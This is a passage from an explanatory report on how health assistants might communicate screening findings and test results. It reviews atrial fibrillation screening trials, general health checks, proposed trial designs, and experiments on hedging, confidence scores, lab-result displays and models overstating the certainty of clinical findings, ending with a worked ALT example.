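LOOP changed treatment much more. Anticoagulants were started by 29.7% of people with an implant and 13.1% of people without one. But if the extra 16.6% of people treated had only an average risk of stroke, treating them would prevent about 11% of all strokes, and LOOP was too small to detect that. Many strokes also have causes that anticoagulants for AF don't address. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports that strokes caused by clots from the heart were relatively rare in LOOP, and that the implants did not significantly reduce disabling or fatal strokes.

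In both Swedish trials, the screened and control groups used anticoagulants at similar rates by the end. This may explain why bleeding did not increase, but it leaves unclear what reduced the strokes, if anything did. Langén and colleagues suggest that the invitation may have prompted people to get treatment for high blood pressure, cholesterol or diabetes. If so, some of the 7% came from contact with a clinic, and a watch that only checks heart rhythm might not provide that benefit.

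### Brief episodes and overdiagnosis

The people with newly detected AF in LOOP were in AF for a median of 0.13% of the time, or about an hour a month. Twenty-eight short recordings over two weeks would have at most a 4% chance of detecting AF in such a person. For someone who is in AF a tenth of the time, the chance could be as high as 95%. Occasional checks therefore tend to find people whose AF is frequent or constant, while an implant finds nearly everyone who ever has it. *Age and Sex Specific Prevalence of Clinical and Screen-Detected Atrial Fibrillation* reports that only 6% of the implant group had an episode longer than 24 hours, so about four fifths of the people in whom the implant found AF never had one that long.

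Short episodes of AF seem to carry a lower risk of stroke than long ones. If many people with short episodes would never have had a stroke from their AF, detecting it was overdiagnosis, and an anticoagulant exposes them to a risk of bleeding for little benefit. But the screening trials don't prove that short episodes are harmless. LOOP found the most short episodes and has the most favourable stroke estimate in the table, though with a wide margin of error.

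The ARTESiA trial tested treatment in people with brief, symptomless AF. The anticoagulant apixaban prevented more strokes than aspirin but caused more bleeding (American College of Cardiology, *AHA Late-Breaker ARTESiA*, 2024). So some of these people benefit from treatment, and which ones depends heavily on their other risks. Johnson and colleagues cite studies that link short episodes to stroke in people already at high risk. *Digital Technologies For Atrial Fibrillation in Older Adults* (American College of Cardiology, 2025) suggests that screening people aged 65 to 74 may balance stroke prevention and bleeding better than screening everyone over 75.

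An assistant that finds a two-minute episode of atrial fibrillation in someone's record should therefore give its length and how often such episodes occur, along with the person's age and other risk factors. Saying only "You have atrial fibrillation" would not distinguish this person from someone whose heart is always out of rhythm.

Watches miss many short episodes of atrial fibrillation. *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration* (Uhe, 2026) reports that detection in stroke patients depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long people wore the device. Missing short episodes may spare some healthy people an unnecessary diagnosis, but it is a more serious weakness after a stroke, when even a short episode may justify treatment.

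### Trials that measured anxiety

None of the seven trials pooled by Langén and colleagues had anxiety or quality of life as a main outcome. The best randomised evidence is still the null result for stroke survivors in the previous section. Both that result and the findings on false alerts come from Pulsewatch, a trial of only 120 people who received either a watch and an ECG patch or the patch alone.

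A trial of this size could miss substantial distress in the few people who get an alert. About 18% of the watch wearers in one analysis got an alert over 14 days. If each alert raised a person's anxiety by 5 points on the 21-point scale, the watch group's average would rise by only 0.9 points. With 120 people and a typical spread of 4.5 points, the margin of error on the difference between groups is at least 1.6 points.

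Pulsewatch participants also had more support than most watch owners. Tran and colleagues report that staff trained them in person and phoned the watch group on the third and seventh days. *Accuracy, Usability, and Adherence of Smartwatches for Atrial Fibrillation Detection* reports that the developers designed the software to keep false alerts rare to avoid worrying people. The lower health ratings after false alerts come from comparing people within the watch group, so random assignment doesn't rule out other explanations for them.

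### General health checks

AF screening looks for one condition, while an assistant reads many kinds of data. General health checks are a closer comparison because they test people without symptoms for several diseases or risk factors at once. The Cochrane review *General health checks in adults for reducing morbidity and mortality from disease* (Krogsbøll, Jørgensen and Gøtzsche, 2019) combined results from 15 randomised trials with 251,891 participants. The risk ratio was 1.00 (0.97–1.03) for death from any cause, 1.01 (0.92–1.12) for death from cancer and 1.05 (0.95–1.17) for stroke.

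These results make it unlikely that broad testing reduces deaths by more than about 3%. They cover younger adults better than the AF trials do, since the review left out trials restricted to older people. However, many of the trials began decades ago, when doctors had fewer good treatments for the risk factors the checks found. Doctors also tested many people in the control groups during ordinary care. The trials reported too little about unnecessary follow-up to show how much harm the checks did.

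### How far the results apply to assistants

Finding AF benefits younger people less because their risk of stroke is lower. If a 35-year-old has a 0.5% risk of stroke over ten years and screening reduces it by the same 7%, preventing one stroke would take about 2,900 offers of screening, compared with 148 at age 75. The real number is probably higher, because AF is rare at 35. Johnson and colleagues note that people with confirmed AF in the Apple and Huawei studies averaged 59 and 56 years old, and that many would have too low a stroke risk to benefit from anticoagulants.

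Monitoring more signals also produces more findings nobody was looking for. The implants in LOOP detected slow heart rhythms without symptoms as well as AF, and Langén and colleagues warn that this may have led to unnecessary pacemakers. Fainting and sudden death were no less common in the monitored group. An assistant that reads blood tests, sleep and blood pressure can produce many more findings of this kind, and screening trials have not studied most of them.

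How findings are followed up may matter as much as how many there are. In EQUAL, two cardiac nurses reviewed the ECGs within 24 hours, a cardiologist checked suspicious ones, and the team phoned the patient if the problem was real. Of 37 people with at least one watch ECG initially labelled as AF, 17 turned out not to have it. Everyone with a diagnosis started an anticoagulant. The Omron study had no such service, and about half of the people with AF on their recordings still had no diagnosis a year later. An assistant that only advises its user to see a doctor is closer to the Omron study, so its correct alerts would probably lead to treatment less often than those in EQUAL.

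VITAL-AF also suggests that extra checks may add little for people who already see a doctor regularly. They could add more for people who don't, but Langén and colleagues note that those most reluctant to take part in screening are often those who would benefit most. People who buy a watch and connect their records to an assistant may likewise be healthier than average.

### The missing trial

A trial of an assistant's alerts should give both groups the assistant but only one of them the alerts. If the control group had no assistant, the trial couldn't separate the effect of the alerts from the effects of the assistant's other features. A new trial of home blood pressure monitors makes a similar comparison, giving one group a monitor that detects atrial fibrillation and the other a conventional monitor, according to UCSF's *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?*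 (2026).

A trial of the assistant could go further by identifying when people in both groups qualify for an alert, but showing the alert to only one group. Researchers could then compare people who got an alert with people who would have got the same one. This comparison avoids the dilution that weakens the Pulsewatch result. Suppose 5% of users qualify for an alert in a year, and an alert raises the share who have further tests from 20% to 35%. Detecting the difference across all users would take about 90,000 people, while comparing only those who qualify would take about 270, who could come from 5,400 users. Urgent findings, such as a dangerous potassium level, would still have to be shown to everyone.

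The researchers should measure anxiety a few days after each alert and again months later, to separate a fright from lasting worry. They should also count appointments, tests, procedures and new treatments. At the end, they should give the same diagnostic test to everyone who qualified for an alert, whether or not they saw it, and to a random sample of those who never qualified. That would show how often the alerts were right and how often the assistant failed to give one when it should have, without relying on who chose to see a doctor.

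Such a trial couldn't show whether alerts prevent strokes in young adults. If the risk of stroke over the follow-up period were 0.5%, detecting a 7% reduction in that risk would take more than a million people. The trial could show how much of a burden alerts place on their recipients and whether they lead to correct diagnoses, and researchers could use treatment trials to estimate the benefit of those diagnoses.

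Apple began a much larger study in November 2026, with plans to recruit 200,000 US adults to learn how people interact with conversational health AI (Landi, 2026, *HLTH26*). Participants must be at least 21, and sharing their Apple health data is optional (Levytam, 2026, *Apple Launches Health AI Study With OpenEvidence for U.S. Adults*). Comparing those who share their data with those who don't would have the same problem as the Utah records, because people worried about their hearts may be more willing to share. Apple could avoid this by randomly choosing which willing participants have their data connected first.

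## Experiments on wording: how people understand stated uncertainty

Researchers can compare wordings by showing people different versions of the same answer or result and asking what they believe and what they would do. This is cheaper than a trial of an assistant's alerts, which would test only the wording the assistant used. Most participants answered quiz questions or imagined that a blood test was theirs, so the evidence is stronger on how people understand wording than on how they act.

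### What people infer from an explanation

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. Each person saw 40 exam or trivia questions, each with an answer and explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o. Nobody saw the probability the model had internally assigned to its answer.

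People who read the models' ordinary explanations could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their judgements was about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' internal probabilities. On the exam questions, people also overestimated how often the models were right.

Another 179 participants saw explanations that began with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". These phrases shifted people's confidence in the expected direction for all three models. The longest explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the shortest had nine words and gave no reasons. People trusted the longest explanations more but were no better at spotting errors with them (an AUROC of 0.54, against 0.57 for the shortest). This is a concern for assistants, which tend to write long answers.

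The researchers then kept only the responses in which the phrase matched the model's internal probability, such as "I am not sure" for a low one. With these responses, people's confidence was better calibrated than with ordinary explanations, and they were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models are old, but the result probably still applies because it is mostly about how people read.

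Judging the model more accurately did not improve people's own answers to the exam questions. They usually lacked the knowledge to correct the model. When they rejected its answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Someone who learns that an interpretation is doubtful also needs a way to resolve the doubt, such as a repeat test.

### Hedges and confidence scores on medical questions

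In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look up information. Most also saw answers from an AI search engine, which were wrong for four of the eight questions. In two of the groups, a randomly chosen half of the AI's answers began with a hedge instead of a plain yes or no.

| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Correct | Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) |
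|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but…" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| AI with "It's not clear, but…" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | not asked |

Only the first-person hedges changed agreement and accuracy significantly compared with no hedges. This is weak evidence for writing hedges in the first person, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. People who saw impersonal hedges also agreed with the AI less when it hedged (71%) than when it did not (85%).

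The hedges were placed at random, so they didn't indicate which answers were wrong. They probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers, so the hedges may have made them more careful on every question. Checking helped because the AI was wrong half the time, and the people without AI still did best. Random hedges would help less if the assistant were nearly always right, and could do harm if users began to doubt correct answers.

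Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested numerical scores on similar questions with 192 people in four groups of 48. A single uncertainty score for the whole answer did not significantly change agreement (66%, against 67% without a score) or accuracy (62% against 66%). Highlighting the words the model was least sure of raised agreement to 73%, although a warning should lower it. But the study made about 30 comparisons with the control group, so one or two would reach significance by chance.

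A third display broke the answer into supporting and opposing arguments, each with its own score. People who saw it clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the control group, and did fewer web searches. They were no more accurate. They may have relied on the scores instead of checking.

These two studies differed in more than their use of words or numbers, so they don't show that words work better. The hedges replaced a flat "yes" or "no" at the start of the answer, while the scores appeared beside it. The scores also came from a small model, and the researchers deliberately did not select them for quality. Displaying scores can't help people find errors if the scores are just as high when the model is wrong.

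### Constant hedging and false precision

If an assistant hedges everything, its users may learn to ignore the hedges. Villavicencio and colleagues note that people often accept wrong answers even though the major AI platforms all warn that their models make mistakes. Ignoring a warning attached to every answer is fairly sensible, because it doesn't help users tell which answers are likely to be wrong. The remedy is to hedge some claims and not others, as in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, where phrases matched to the model's confidence helped people do this. We don't know whether users would still notice selective hedges after months, because Kim and colleagues tested only eight questions. Frequent hedging could also lose a product users, since people were less willing to use the AI that said "I'm not sure".

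Very cautious answers can also omit things the user needs to know. In *Checkup2Action*, Xiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) had models turn real check-up reports into lists of follow-up actions. Under a rule against diagnoses and treatment advice, GPT-5.1's lists matched 53% of the issues physicians had identified. Without the rule they matched 83%, but they also contained more claims like "highly suspicious early-stage lung cancer". For the patient in that example, the list written under the rule reported a nodule, a mildly raised tumour marker and a family history, and recommended follow-up imaging.

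Much of that 30-point gap may come from wording. Matches depended on similar wording, and the physicians' summaries could use diagnostic terms that the cautious version had to avoid. Both versions also produced nearly as many items as the physicians, differing on average by less than half an item per report. The cautious lists therefore probably omitted less than the 53% suggests.

A single number can suggest more precision than the data support. "You have a 47% chance of hypertension" sounds exact, but the published margin of error for people under 30 with an Apple Watch alert is 39% to 56%. It is better to give the range, such as "between 4 and 6 in 10", than to say "about even", which also hides the imprecision and means different things to different people.

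In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether models can choose suitable words themselves. They gave nine models simulated predictions, each made up of 100 probability estimates for one event. For each prediction, the models picked one of seven terms for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 out of 1 on likelihood, and its terms were close to those experts use for the same probabilities. Most of the other models, many of them small, did much worse.

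No model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty, and most answers were "somewhat certain" or "somewhat uncertain". The test exaggerates this weakness because it penalised models for leaving terms unused, even though there was little reason to call any of its predictions "completely uncertain". Their ranges ran from about 3 percentage points either side for the most certain to about 14 for the least certain. With a score based on the spread of the estimates, GPT-5.4 reached 0.57, still well below its score for likelihood. This is another reason for an assistant to state a range instead of describing it in words.

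Natural frequencies express a probability as a count of people, such as "7 in 100 people like you". They make it easier to say which group the number describes. "Of 100 people under 30 who get this alert, about 47 have hypertension" is clearer than "47%", which a user could mistake for the watch's accuracy. An assistant should also explain whom "people like you" refers to, because the people counted may share only the user's age. None of the experiments described here compared counts with percentages, so they don't show whether users understand counts better.

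### Displays that reduce needless alarm

A laboratory report usually shows a result next to its reference interval, and many people treat anything outside the interval as urgent. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 1,618 US adults to imagine receiving three results, each shown on a line. For one group, each line also had a mark beyond the reference interval, labelled "many doctors are not concerned until here". For the liver enzyme ALT, this mark was at 160.

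The table shows how many people would contact a doctor urgently or go to hospital about the milder results.

| Result | Range only | Coloured categories | Colour gradient | Range and doctors' marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALT of 80 | 55.8% | 58.1% | 48.2% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine of 2.2 | 56.7% | 53.5% | 52.3% | 35.2% |
| Platelets of 135 | 50.0% | 53.3% | 51.6% | 44.2% |

Compared with the range alone, the marker reduced urgent plans by about 21 percentage points for ALT and creatinine. The smaller fall for platelets could be due to chance. Coloured categories such as "borderline high" did not help, although an assistant might choose them because they look informative.

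*Patient Experiences With Online Laboratory Test Presentations From Access to Activation* (Lustria, Atrinawati and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of people who view their results online. People found the phrase "not optimal" alarming and preferred neutral explanations next to the result. They judged urgency more accurately when shown a single goal range than when shown a goal range and a standard range together. In one study described in *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, adding personalised information to a line display made the risk seem higher, but people preferred the personalised version.

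The intentions people report in an experiment may not predict what patients do. The review by Lustria and colleagues includes a sample of over 829,000 real test results. Patients messaged their clinician within a day for 17% of the results they viewed, and giving them patient-friendly educational material did not meaningfully reduce the messages. Some patients write to check that a clinician has seen the result, which an assistant's explanation can't confirm.

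### Whether reassurance hides serious results

The doctors' marker did not make people dismiss very abnormal results. For an ALT of 360, the average urgency rating was 5.32 out of 6 with the marker and 5.44 with the range alone. This difference could be due to chance, as could those for the other two tests. However, each person had just seen a milder result on the same test, which makes the serious one stand out. The serious results were also beyond the marker, so the experiment didn't test how people respond to a worrying value just short of it.

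A creatinine result of 2.2 shows the danger. It is well above the typical upper limit of 1.3 for men. It may be routine for someone with long-standing, stable kidney disease, but it needs prompt attention in someone whose result was 1.0 last year. Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that the marker should depend on the patient. An assistant with the earlier results could move the marker, or leave it out when the change is large.

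People can also miss serious results in plain displays. In *Numeracy and Literacy Independently Predict Patients' Ability to Identify Out-of-Range Test Results*, participants imagined having diabetes and a goal of keeping their A1c below 7%, then saw a table of results with the standard ranges but no high or low flags. Lustria and colleagues report that only 51% recognised that an A1c of 8.4% was out of range.

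Colour and grouping may not stop patients from underestimating how urgent their test results are. Fraccaro, Vigo and colleagues (2018), in *Presentation of laboratory test results in patient portals*, showed 20 kidney transplant patients sets of 28 results in three formats, two of which highlighted or grouped the abnormal values. Each patient saw six sets that called for action within four weeks, and 65% of patients chose to wait three months for their next appointment in at least one of the six. An average error rate of about 16% per set would produce that figure if errors were independent. Patients had particular trouble with the moderate cases, which needed an appointment but not an emergency call.

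In the studies that *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results* reviewed, no format changed how serious people thought extreme results were. This is only partly reassuring, because people may underestimate how serious a result is in every format. A message that includes how soon to act as well as how worried to be can address both underestimates and overestimates. None of these experiments measured whether reassurance delayed anyone's care.

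### How "possible" becomes "definite"

An assistant that reads medical records also has to preserve the doubts doctors wrote into them. Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, marked each of 9,184 findings in 1,200 clinical documents with one of five levels, including "probable", "possible" and "absent". Three models then either summarised each document for another clinician or rewrote it in plain language for the patient. The table gives the range across the models, counting only findings the new text still mentioned.

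| Task | Kept the original level | Became definite |
|---|---|---|
| Summary for a clinician | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Same, with instructions to preserve uncertainty | 56–63% | 24–29% |
| Plain-language version for the patient | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Same, with instructions to preserve uncertainty | 43–48% | 34–40% |

When the models changed how certain a statement was, they nearly always made it more certain. Patients got the more distorted version, although they are the least able to notice that "possible pneumonia" has become "pneumonia". Instructions helped only partly, as did the prompts that limited overreach in the student audit.

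The true error rates may be lower. When two of the researchers checked a sample of the marked findings, only 82% were correct, so even a perfect rewrite might not score 100%. The markings came from a list of clinical phrases. If the scoring of the new text relied on the same list, a plain phrase such as "the doctors aren't sure" could count as lost uncertainty. About a third of the findings were firm statements of absence, such as "no evidence of pneumonia", so the figures don't apply only to findings described as "possible". The three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b) are well behind the leading models of late 2026.

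Failure to recognise uncertainty doesn't seem to be the main cause. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash put 78% of 500 phrases at the right level of uncertainty, and it did worst on "possible". An assistant could therefore list each finding with its level before rewriting a report, then check the new text against the list. This should catch many cases where a hedge disappears.

### One blood result in three versions

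Suppose a user with no symptoms has a panel of 50 blood tests, and one result is slightly high. Their ALT is 48, the laboratory's upper limit is 45, and last year the same laboratory measured 38. The other liver tests are normal. Assume that the assistant has decided the result is worth mentioning. An overconfident message might read:

> Your liver enzymes are high and rising, which indicates early fatty liver disease. Stop drinking alcohol and see a liver specialist.

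The rise is 26%, well within ALT's reference change value of 56%, and nothing in the record identifies a cause. The firm tone would probably persuade many users anyway, as "I am sure" did in the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues. An over-hedged message has the opposite problem:

> Your ALT may be slightly high, which could mean many things or nothing. I can't be certain, so I suggest talking to a healthcare professional.

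This would fit almost any result on the panel, including a dangerous one. It even hedges the fact that 48 is above 45, so the user can't tell which part is in doubt. A better message separates what the assistant knows from what it doesn't:

| Part | Message | Reason for the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | "Your ALT, a liver enzyme, was 48, just above your laboratory's limit of 45. Last year it was 38." | Half of the people who saw a plain table missed a high A1c, so the message says outright that the result is high. It avoids alarming terms such as "not optimal". |
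| Inferred | "A rise this small is often normal variation, but I can't rule out a real change." | The hedge covers only the doubtful claim. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers better when the hedges matched the model's confidence. |
| Common in healthy people | "About 25 in 1,000 healthy people have an ALT above the limit. With 50 tests, most healthy people have at least one result out of range." | The counts name the group they describe. The panel matters because "25 in 1,000" alone could make the result sound rare and therefore worrying. |
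| Urgency | "This isn't urgent on its own. Many doctors wouldn't treat it as urgent below about 160." | A similar marker cut urgent plans for an ALT of 80 from 56% to 35%, and people still recognised 360 as serious. |
| Unknown | "I don't know whether you drink alcohol, take medicines or supplements, or exercised hard before the test. Any of these can raise ALT." | People who doubted a model's answer could not improve on it without more information. This tells the user what information would help. |
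| What would change the advice | "Ask your doctor about repeating the test in the next month or two. If it's still high, you'll need a check-up to find out why. If your skin or eyes turn yellow, get medical help straight away." | In the study by Fraccaro and colleagues, patients often chose to wait when a result needed action, so the message gives a time limit and says when waiting would be wrong. |

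Some of the numbers need checking before an assistant uses them. "25 in 1,000" applies only if the laboratory's limit is the top of an ordinary reference interval. The figure of 160 comes from clinicians who advised on one experiment, so a real service would need its own doctors to agree on a marker and who should see it.

The message is also longer than the long explanations that raised people's trust without improving their judgement. An assistant could show the result, its urgency and the next step first, and give the rest on request. Nobody has tested this message. A fair test would include people with seriously abnormal results as well as mild ones, because wording that calms everyone would look successful if all the results were mild.
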